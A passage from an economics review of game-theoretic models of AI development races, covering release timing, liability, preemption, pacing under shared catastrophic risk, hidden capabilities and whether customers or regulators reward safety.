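Safety demand favoured the careful developer in the two-developer game at the start of this report, but here it can favour the firm that took the risk and was lucky. If buyers' preference for a track record raises k enough, it can eliminate the waiting equilibrium, as any other first-mover advantage would.

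The size of the premium should depend on how accurate the test is. Suppose that λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that one firm's product has already proved safe, and that the other firm's has passed its test. The chance that the second product is unsafe is 1.1 per cent if the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe products, and 5.3 per cent if it catches half. A better test should therefore shrink the premium, if buyers believe the result. Test results are private in the model, so whether demand for safety encourages firms to wait depends partly on whether buyers can judge a product's safety before it is in wide use.

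### Liability and other remedies

Choi and colleagues recommend first setting liability so that a monopolist would release at the socially best time. This happens if L = D/(1 + C), where L is the liability, D is the harm that an unsafe product does to society, and C is the benefit that consumers get from a safe product per unit of profit. If D is 15 and C is 2, L should be 5. Liability is lower than the harm because the firm also ignores the part of the benefit that goes to consumers.

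With two firms, this level of liability aligns their joint interest with the public's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour reducing k and ρ. Public support for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would reduce k by giving customers cheaper alternatives to the leader's product. Giving academic researchers more computing power and data could reduce ρ by making AI systems less alike. Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation, such as the EU AI Act, because governments have limited influence over k and ρ, and fear of missing out can sustain a race even when k is moderate.

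Higher liability could also offset the first-mover advantage. In the example with a perfect test and k = 0.8, racing is the only equilibrium when L is 5. Raising L to 6 makes waiting an equilibrium too, and a firm should then wait if it thinks its rival is more than 8 per cent likely to wait. At L = 7, waiting is the only equilibrium. As with a temporary rise in safety demand, liability could then fall back to 6 without restarting the race, but a fall to 5 would restart it.

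### Reversible harm, identical firms and fixed prices

The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and so stop the harm. Suppose instead that an unsafe product stays in use and the firm remains liable in the second period. In the example with a perfect test, this adds at least 0.8 to the expected loss from releasing alone, while Ep is at most 0.36. Both firms would then wait, whatever the value of k. The added liability deters a firm only if it can pay. If the first accident would bankrupt the firm, it has nothing more to lose from the second, so irreversible harm to the public would not deter it.

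In this model, the firms are also identical and agree about the risk. If one firm thinks the danger is lower, the waiting equilibrium can disappear, as in the stag hunt, and here a small disagreement is enough. A firm that believes λ is 0.15 expects to profit from releasing immediately, so at k = 0.7 a rival that believes λ is 0.2 does better by releasing early too.

In the main model, competition divides the market but doesn't lower prices. Choi and colleagues also consider the case where profit per customer falls when both firms are selling. Each firm then has less reason to release early, because a larger share of the market is worth less. In the example with k = 0.8, a 10 per cent fall in profit per customer makes waiting an equilibrium alongside racing, and a 20 per cent fall makes waiting the only equilibrium.

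Choi and colleagues nevertheless find that price competition can widen the conditions for a race to the bottom, in which firms release early even though they would jointly prefer to wait. Price competition lowers each firm's own incentive to release early, but it lowers their joint profit from doing so even more.

Developers also have an option between releasing a product and holding it back, which is to give some users early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a lab that gives a new model to cyber defenders before the public. An attacker needs only to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, whereas a defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the model at once, the attacker keeps this advantage. Early access gives the defender time to catch up, and in the paper's calculations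 it is the best choice for both defenders and the lab. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

The lab in that model loses something by delaying public release, but has no competitor that could release first. If it had one, it might permanently lose market share by delaying, and a strong first-mover advantage could make that loss too large for the lab to give defenders early access.

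### Releasing a moment before a rival

In a model with only two release dates, a firm that wants to be first must give up a whole period of testing. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lets firms release at any moment. Each firm's product improves over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, but later payoffs are discounted. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half.

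In Qi's numerical example, a monopolist would release at time 2.40. Two firms can't both wait that long, because either could release a moment earlier, with a product almost as good, and raise its share from one half to α. The same is true at any slightly earlier date, so the first release gets earlier until leading is worth no more than following later with a better product. This happens at time 0.72 when α = 0.6 and at 0.38 when α = 0.7. Even when α is only 0.51, the first release comes at 1.67.

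Any first-mover advantage therefore rules out joint waiting as an equilibrium in Qi's model, whereas in the example from Choi and colleagues it remains an equilibrium until k reaches 0.78. The results differ because a firm that goes first in Choi and colleagues' example has to accept an expected loss of 0.2, while a firm that does so in Qi's model gives up only a moment's development.

Preemption in continuous time doesn't always have this effect. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found equilibria in which two firms both adopt a technology late, provided the gain from preemption is small enough. The outcome depends on how much a firm gains by moving just ahead of its rival, and in Qi's model even the shortest lead secures the whole advantage.

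Other parts of Qi's analysis are less reliable. Qi concludes that both firms release at the preemption time, which is 0.38 when α = 0.7. If they did, each would get a payoff of 0.153, but either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. In equilibrium, one firm releases early and the other late.

A mandatory waiting period, during which firms couldn't improve a product they had announced, would delay the product without changing it. The wait reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same proportion, so it gives firms no reason to change when they announce. This contradicts Qi's further argument that the rule would backfire by making firms announce earlier and release worse products.

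Real developers release one model after another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats this as a repeated preemption game, and finds that a firm whose rivals keep pace would rather jump ahead or fall back than stay level. Anthropic, the leading developer, made 8 of the 30 frontier releases in the paper's sample, and its median release came a week after a rival's. This short gap suggests Anthropic was responding to its rivals, though some short gaps would occur by chance when several companies release often.

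### Disasters that harm both sides

In the model of Choi and colleagues, each firm bears only the losses from its own accidents, so a larger L discourages early release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a disaster that harms both sides equally, whichever of them deploys AGI. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other, that deploying it costs 10, and that it is safe with probability 0.6. If it is unsafe, each side loses 200. The leader then expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −80, so leading is better by 50. If each side would lose 400 instead, the leader expects −110 and the follower −160. Leading is still better by 50 because a larger disaster lowers both sides' expected payoffs by the same amount.

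This comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the first side doesn't. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −30, so a side that was sure its rival would hold back should hold back too. The paper makes the same point in discussing verification, arguing that a leader can wait if monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. It predicts that this restraint will fail near the end of the race, when a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to go first.

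The same assumption explains why the paper's conclusion differs from that of the RAND model, where mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. The two countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, but in the preemption model the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration as given.

The size of the disaster matters again if one developer thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, because the worse it considers a disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy first. Suppose it puts the probability of safety at 0.6 for its own AGI and 0.5 for its rival's. Letting the rival go first would then lower its expected payoff by a further 20 if a disaster means a loss of 200, and by a further 40 if the loss is 400.

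A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. The paper calculates that a penalty of twice each side's loss from the disaster (400 in the first example) would make a side deploy only when the two sides' combined expected payoff was positive. The paper acknowledges that nobody could put up enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties would still delay deployment. Guaranteeing the follower about 47 per cent of the prize would have the same effect as the full penalty.

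## Models of a continuing race under shared danger

When a disaster would harm every developer, whoever caused it, holding back is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger or leads rivals to do the same. In a race that lasts for years, a developer can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't.

### A single choice

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does not model a race over time. Each side decides only once whether to build superintelligence or pause. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if q, the probability that the winner loses control, exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster. With D = 9, increasing W from 1 to 3 raises this threshold from 10 to 25 per cent.

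The post also assumes that a side loses W if its rival wins and keeps control, and that two sides that both build are equally likely to win. If its rival builds, a side that also builds expects −qD, because its possible gain and loss from the contest cancel out. A side that pauses expects −(1 − q)W − qD. The danger is the same in both cases, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so building is better by (1 − q)W, and racing remains an equilibrium for any q below 1.

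When both equilibria exist, a side should pause if it thinks its rival will pause with probability above (1 − q)W/(qD). At q = 0.4, this threshold is 17 per cent for W = 1 and 50 per cent for W = 3. A larger prize therefore makes pausing riskier, even when mutual pausing is still an equilibrium.

The post notes that the threshold for mutual restraint doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a side whose rival has paused cannot lose. A worse loss does raise the tipping point, however. One commenter objects that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm from disaster, which would put the threshold above 50 per cent. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) is closer to the post, and argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

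Racing remains an equilibrium at such high levels of danger because the post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a second racer adds no danger. In a comment below the post, its author says that restraint can become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI is dangerous too. If either AI could destroy both sides and the two fail independently, joining a race adds q(1 − q) to the chance of disaster and is worthwhile only if q is below W/D. With W = 1 and D = 9, racing is the only equilibrium when q is below 10 per cent and restraint is the only one when q is above about 11 per cent, so the range with two equilibria almost disappears.

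One side's restraint can also reduce the danger if that side is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, that each choose between pausing for maximum safety and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state but keeps it in the contest, so a front-runner that pauses may still win safely. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it less bad, there may be two equilibria, or a race may be the only one.

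Their model also has an outcome in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two are almost level. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become stable.

### A race in which firms can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, starts from the September 2026 calls for pacing and examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

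There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can occur at any moment, and the hazard rate may increase with the firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if development pauses, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns exp(αA − βA′) per unit of time. Its profit therefore rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

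Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Each pattern is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by departing from it at any position, including those where one firm is ahead.

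Because the hazard can change during a race, they summarise it as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same to the firms. There are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

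The lower cutoff comes from a firm's incentive to abandon pacing. Suppose both firms are level at the threshold and one goes to full speed. The worst its rival can do is race too. Compared with pacing, a joint race makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to the hazard. If the extra growth is larger than the hazard, the first firm gains however its rival responds, so no threat can keep it pacing.

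The upper cutoff is the point at which a firm gains by abandoning racing. Suppose a leader is at the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a short time, it avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount whether or not the leader slows, so β doesn't affect the comparison. If the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the leader gains by slowing, so racing at every position is no longer its best choice.

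Only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. If a firm level with a racing rival slows down, the rival goes ahead and the danger is unchanged. Two level firms could therefore both race even above the upper cutoff, if each believed the other would keep racing after taking the lead. That belief would be mistaken, because above that cutoff a leader does better to slow down.

### Why the two parts of a first-mover advantage act differently

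When the hazard above the threshold is constant, it equals the effective hazard. The table gives the cutoffs for this case and the equilibria when the hazard is 0.75.

| α | β | g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Racing only |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Both |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Both |
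| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pacing only |

Both α and β contribute to the first-mover advantage. A firm with a lead of G earns exp((α + β)G) times as much as its rival, so raising α or β by the same amount has the same effect on this ratio, but not on the equilibria. A firm benefits from α whenever it advances, even if its rival keeps up, so a higher α raises both cutoffs. With a higher β, a firm loses more when its rival advances. This makes a joint race less attractive relative to joint pacing, which lowers the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff doesn't change, because there the rival races whether or not the firm does.

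If progress mainly moves customers from one firm to another, α and β should rise together. The fourth row shows the effect of adding 0.5 to each. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, so pacing is as easy to sustain as before, but the upper cutoff rises to 1.25, so racing remains an equilibrium at higher levels of danger. In the models with one or two release dates, a firm that moved early could keep the customers it took. Here, a firm cannot build a lead by racing because its rival can respond immediately. Evidence that leaders earn much more than followers is therefore not enough to show that racing is the only equilibrium.

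Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the cutoffs stay above zero even as g approaches 1, so faster safety research alone may not eliminate racing as an equilibrium. Patience also favours pacing in this case, because the danger is greatest late in the race, but patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant.

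Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the hazard. Gan considers 75 and 25 per cent chances of catastrophe for an 18-month race, which correspond to average hazard rates of about 0.92 and 0.19 a year. If g is 0.5, racing is an equilibrium at the higher rate only if a year of full-speed development would multiply a firm's profits at least sixfold while its rival's capability stayed the same. At the lower rate, a profit increase of about 50 per cent is enough.

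### When a leader waits for a follower

A leader at the threshold can slow to speed g and let its rival catch up. If its lead is G, this takes G/(1 − g) units of time, and the leader's profits suffer as the follower improves. If both firms then pace, the leader's payoff per unit of its current profit is

1/B + (P − 1/B)exp(−BG/(1 − g)),

where B = r + β − gα and P = 1/(r − g(α − β)). P is the value of joint pacing, and 1/B is what the leader would get if the wait never ended.

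With r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the leader's payoff from waiting is 0.333 + 0.067exp(−6G), where G is its lead. At a constant hazard of 0.75, racing forever gives a payoff of 0.364, so the leader waits only if its lead is below about 0.13. The follower closes a lead of that size in 0.26 units of time. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader waits however large its lead is.

A small lead thus makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Roussel and colleagues find that states are most likely to race when they are almost level. The results differ because the models treat the rival's ability to respond differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state commits to racing or pausing and may overtake a rival that has paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that starts to pull ahead can expect its rival to speed up at once.

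Waiting is worthwhile for the leader only if the follower will stop racing when it catches up. In an example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if it races immediately, and about 0.370 if it waits and both firms then pace. But if the follower always races, the leader has to resume racing once they are level and gets only 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

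The follower has a reason to catch up quickly. If it is slow, the leader has to wait longer for joint pacing to begin and may decide to race instead.

Firms can miss the chance to pace by starting too late. Once they are above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues in the meantime. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.75, two firms that are level will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.085 units of time. If it is longer, they race forever even under the pacing strategy. At a hazard of 1.5, where racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium, they will wait for up to about 0.23 units.

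### The threat of renewed racing

Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as both have done so and races forever after any departure. The threat to race is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium in this range. Fudenberg and Koh show that this strategy works for many other profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every point.

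The threat can support cooperation only if a firm that pauses can resume development. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger ends when both have stopped. With the same profit function, a firm whose rival has stopped will continue if the hazard is below α. If the hazard is also above α − β, both firms would be better off if both stopped, but neither can get the other to stop by stopping first.

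Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and r plus the hazard is below α, both firms can earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing. Each waits while the other races because it expects its own turn later, and because departing from the arrangement would start a permanent race. Taking turns raises capability above the safety threshold, so the firms gain by accepting a risk of disaster.

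### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's progress immediately, but real developers often have internal models that are more capable than their released ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a new model stays hidden for a lag L before the firm deploys it. Before deployment, the new model earns no profit and creates no danger.

If one firm secretly starts racing while its rival paces, the rival learns of this only after time L. It can then race too, but the first firm keeps a permanent lead of (1 − g)L. With r = 3, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.75, secretly racing is worth

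0.444 − 0.081exp(−2.25L),

and pacing is worth 0.4. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is at most about 0.27 units of time. The longest tolerable lag increases with the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

If the lag is zero, a firm that abandons pacing gains nothing from its rival's slowness, and the lower cutoff applies. If the rival never finds out, the firm compares the hazard only with its own extra profit growth, and the upper cutoff applies.

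The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years, and a lag of 0.27 is 2.7 years. But a year of full-speed development would then raise a firm's profits by only about 22 per cent if its rival made no progress. A larger gain from development would shorten the tolerable lag.

A firm may therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside the company, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Such access makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

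The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful if developers use them for their own research. An internal model could then cause a disaster before rivals knew it existed.

### Monitoring a rival that may never stop

Monitoring has a more complicated effect when firms doubt each other's willingness to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may be a type that never stops, and news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, there is also an equilibrium in which two willing firms stop immediately. With high trust, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever.

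Faster news can move firms out of the intermediate range in the wrong direction. In one of the paper's examples, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. This is enough to matter because the hazard rate is ten times the discount rate, so a successful halt is very valuable. The result depends on the average delay:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
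- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, only racing is an equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.
- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm gains by stopping first, since a willing rival will soon follow.

A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse. The problem is probably smaller when firms can reverse a pause, because a firm that stops first can start again if its rival doesn't follow.

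### What the model of pacing leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has only two firms. If a third firm were at the frontier and always raced, the other two could not reduce the danger by slowing down together. Pacing would work only if the third firm joined them or they were far enough ahead to keep it from setting the pace.

The two firms also agree about the hazard and know where the safety threshold is. With the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 would abandon pacing even if its rival believed it was 0.9. On the other hand, the firms count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

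The model takes safety progress as given, so firms cannot speed it up by paying for research. If they could, each might prefer to let the other pay, since both would benefit from a higher threshold. Slower development could also reduce g if safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Firms that paced would then have to go more slowly than the model implies.

Finally, no customer in the model cares about safety. A firm's profit depends only on the two capabilities, and a firm above the safety threshold can sell its product as easily as one at the threshold. If customers paid less for capability beyond the threshold, α would in effect be lower above it, and both cutoffs would fall. With α at 1.4 above the threshold, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.7. At a hazard of 0.75, pacing would be an equilibrium and racing would not.

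## Models in which customers reward safety

A developer pays for extra care whether or not anyone notices, but wins business by it only if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Customers can therefore sustain a safety-competitive equilibrium only if they can tell the difference or can rely on someone who can.

### What buyers can find out

Askell and colleagues argue that if buyers know how safe each product is, either before release or from the accidents that follow, they will refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. They doubt that buyers of AI will know enough. Consumers can't evaluate aviation software for themselves, and even the people who build neural networks find them hard to explain. Buyers could wait to learn from accidents which products are unsafe, but some accidents are irreversible. Waiting also favours a developer that released early and was lucky, as in the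 model of Choi and colleagues.

A premium for safety makes developers careful only if buyers detect unsafe products often enough. In an invented example, suppose that care costs a developer 1 and that buyers pay a premium of 4 for a product they believe is safe. They detect an unsafe product with probability q before they buy. A careful developer gains 4 − 1 = 3 and a fast one gains 4(1 − q), so care is the better choice only if 4q is above 1. In general, the premium times the probability of detection must exceed the cost of care. If buyers in this example detect fewer than a quarter of unsafe products, developers will be fast, even though every buyer would pay four times the cost of making the product safe.

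This calculation assumes that buyers trust any product in which they find no fault, which would be unwise if most developers were fast. Suppose buyers know the share h of developers that are careful, but not which ones. A product that passes their checks is then safe with probability h/(h + (1 − h)(1 − q)), and they pay that fraction of the full premium. With q at 0.5 and h at 0.2, the probability is one third and buyers pay a premium of 1.33. Being careful raises a developer's expected premium by only 0.67, which is less than it costs, so developers are fast and buyers' low expectations prove correct. With h at 0.6, buyers pay a premium of 3 and being careful raises the expected premium by 1.5, which is more than it costs, so developers are careful and buyers' high expectations prove correct.

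| Chance that buyers detect an unsafe product | Share of careful developers above which care pays | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Racing only |
| 30% | 78% | Both |
| 50% | 33% | Both |
| 80% | 8% | Both |
| 100% | 0% | Careful only |

Safety demand can produce two equilibria by itself in this model, unlike in the two-developer game, because buyers judge each product partly by the industry's reputation. When one developer becomes careful, buyers will pay more for its rivals' products, which makes care more worthwhile for those rivals. This source of strategic complementarity disappears if buyers can judge each developer separately.

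### Business customers who pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to a large language model from one provider and compete with one another for consumers. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

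The provider first chooses an amount n of safety training. Each business then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much further safety training k to do, and decides how much to sell. A business's cost per unit sold is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. A larger β means that training works faster. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suit a business's needs less well than its own data. If training costs a business λ per unit, it chooses

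k = max(0, K − n^ρ), with K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A is the amount by which the business's profit falls when its unit cost rises by 1, and K is the total amount of training the business wants. If K is 100 and the provider's training is worth 40, the business adds 60. If the provider's training is worth 70, the business adds only 30, and the product is no safer. The provider makes the product safer only if its training is worth more than 100.

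Competition among the businesses raises K above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The business counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are not. The result is a race towards safety instead of away from it. Let m be the number of businesses and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A is then larger than the value that would serve the whole industry by a factor of

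(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ).

When γ is 0.5 and β is 1, two businesses want 15 per cent more safety training than would be best for them jointly, and five businesses want 53 per cent more.

More competition does not always increase safety. In this example, going from two businesses to five reduces K by 17 per cent, because each business sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. The gap widens only because the level that is best for the industry falls faster than K.

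Tsoy's model has one outcome for given market conditions. It assumes that accident costs and the savings from AI are both small compared with the market, so a business's choice of training doesn't depend on its rivals' choices. Without that assumption, the choices would depend on one another but couldn't create a stag hunt, because a safer rival would give a business less reason to train. The rival would take some of its sales, leaving it with less output on which to save accident costs.

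The provider may do too little safety training, because it pays the whole cost but bargaining gives it only a share φ of what access is worth to each business. The businesses would gain jointly by paying it to do more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has finished training. If the businesses pay flat subscriptions and do some safety training of their own, the provider does φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much safety training as would be best for the industry. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, that is a quarter. Fees per token, the unit of text that a model processes, make the shortfall larger.

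As long as the businesses make up the difference, this shortfall makes safety more expensive but does not make the product less safe. The product is less safe only if the industry would have wanted the provider to go beyond K. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider would not change the amount of training, because the provider would raise its fees to recover the money.

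A legal minimum for safety never reduces training in this model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models one general provider and the specialist firms that adapt its technology, reaches the opposite result for weak rules. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and lack of competition and bargaining among businesses.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. The cost formula relies on accidents becoming steadily rarer as training data accumulate, and on businesses bearing the cost of those accidents. Safety training also takes no time in the model, so a provider cannot lose a first-mover advantage by doing it.

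The main model has only one provider, so developers don't compete. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, each matched with its customers before bargaining starts. A business can threaten to switch providers, which lowers fees but, according to Tsoy, leaves safety investment unchanged. Switching must have some cost, because otherwise the providers would undercut one another until none made a profit.

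That conclusion seems to require that each provider keep the same number of customers. A provider's training benefits every business it serves, so the return on that training depends on how many customers the provider has. By Tsoy's formula, halving the number of customers would cut a provider's training to a quarter when ρ is 0.5 and the businesses also train. A safety-competitive equilibrium between developers also depends on safer developers attracting more customers, but providers in the sketch can't attract customers that way.

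### A race in which customers may find out

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two rival developers racing through W rounds of development towards a prize B. In each round, the developers also share sales worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. With probability p, customers find out that a developer is being unsafe and don't use its product in that round. Each developer's payoff per round, excluding the prize and the risk of disaster, is as follows:

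| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − p)b/(s + 1) + pb − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p²)b/2 |

A developer that is unsafe throughout also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000 in most of their examples.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth far more than the 400 in total sales. A safe developer almost certainly loses the prize to an unsafe rival, so being unsafe is always the better response to one. If the rival is safe, being safe is better only when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent. Racing is therefore always an equilibrium, and both developers being safe is a second one only when the risk is above that level.

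Han and colleagues study which outcome prevails in a population of developers that imitate successful ones. They find that safety is risk-dominant only when the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, although when the risk is above 33 per cent, developers would earn more if all were safe. With five developers instead of two, the first threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

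The chance of being found out doesn't appear in any of these thresholds because customers can take away a developer's sales but not the prize. Han and colleagues also consider customers who stay away for many rounds after finding out, but this makes no difference in short races either. If the first-mover advantage is something customers don't provide, such as a decisive lead in capability, their preference for safety can do little to stop a race towards it.

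In a long race, such as one of a million rounds, sales matter more than the prize. The next table uses the same payoffs to compare developers that are always safe with developers that are always unsafe.

| Chance of being found out | Racing is the only equilibrium | Between the two | Safety is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Disaster risk below 58% | Both all safe and all unsafe | Above 70% |
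| 10% | Below 54% | Both all safe and all unsafe | Above 58% |
| 20% | Below 44% | One safe, one unsafe | Above 48% |
| 50% | Never | One safe, one unsafe | Above 17% |

Better-informed customers make safety worthwhile at lower levels of danger, but they also change the outcome at intermediate levels. When customers abandon an unsafe product, its rival gets all the sales, so informed customers benefit a safe developer most when its rival is unsafe. Once the chance of being found out is above about 15 per cent, this effect dominates and the game resembles chicken, with one developer choosing safety while the other sells an unsafe product and risks being found out.

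If customers avoid a developer for long enough after finding out it is unsafe, a long race has the same outcome as if they always found out. An unsafe developer then earns nothing from sales, and being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Developers can also discipline one another in a long race. Han and colleagues include a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. If customers never find out that a developer is unsafe, this strategy is risk-dominant against always being unsafe when the disaster risk is above 25 per cent. For always being safe, the threshold is 64 per cent. But their payoffs exempt the copying developer from disaster even when it is unsafe. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would be about 50 per cent.

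For long races with a low risk of disaster, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking because it raises social welfare. They measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which omits any harm to customers or the public.

### Customers who rely on a regulator

Customers who can't judge a product themselves may rely on someone who can. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators, each gradually copying the most successful of their own group. Users choose whether to adopt AI, and developers choose whether to bear the cost of being safe. Regulators either pay to enforce safety rules by fining unsafe developers, or save the money. Regulators earn income whenever users adopt AI.

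If users can't tell which regulators do their job, regulators spend resources on enforcement and gain nothing from it, so they stop enforcing. Developers then stop being careful. Users adopt the unsafe product if it is still better than nothing, and otherwise don't adopt it. These two outcomes are the only stable ones in which everyone in a population behaves alike, however large the fine.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers careful, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing. Developers then become unsafe again, and enforcement becomes profitable again. Depending on the starting shares and other settings, some simulations enter this cycle, and in others users never come to trust AI and nobody adopts it. Under Alalawi and colleagues' equations, a state with safe products, full adoption and no enforcement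 is unstable, because a developer could save money by taking less care without being fined, although they list this state as stable.

"Discerning" users, who adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, change this result because a regulator that stops enforcing loses its income. The equations imply that safe development, enforcement and adoption are stable together if the fine exceeds the cost of care and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. The simulations reach this outcome in the main example, where the fine is 1.5, care costs 0.5, income is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, but not when enforcement costs 5.

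The bad outcome can persist even when the good one is also possible. If every developer is unsafe and regulators get no extra reward for catching them, a regulator in the main example gains from enforcing only if more than about 14 per cent of users would adopt once it enforced. Below that share, regulators don't enforce, and users are better off not adopting.

Discerning users look at the regulator's reputation, not the developer's, so a single careless developer loses no more customers than a careful one. Only the fine makes care worthwhile. Customers serve to keep the regulator honest. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds media that can investigate developers directly, as a form of "soft" regulation.

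### Customers who check for themselves

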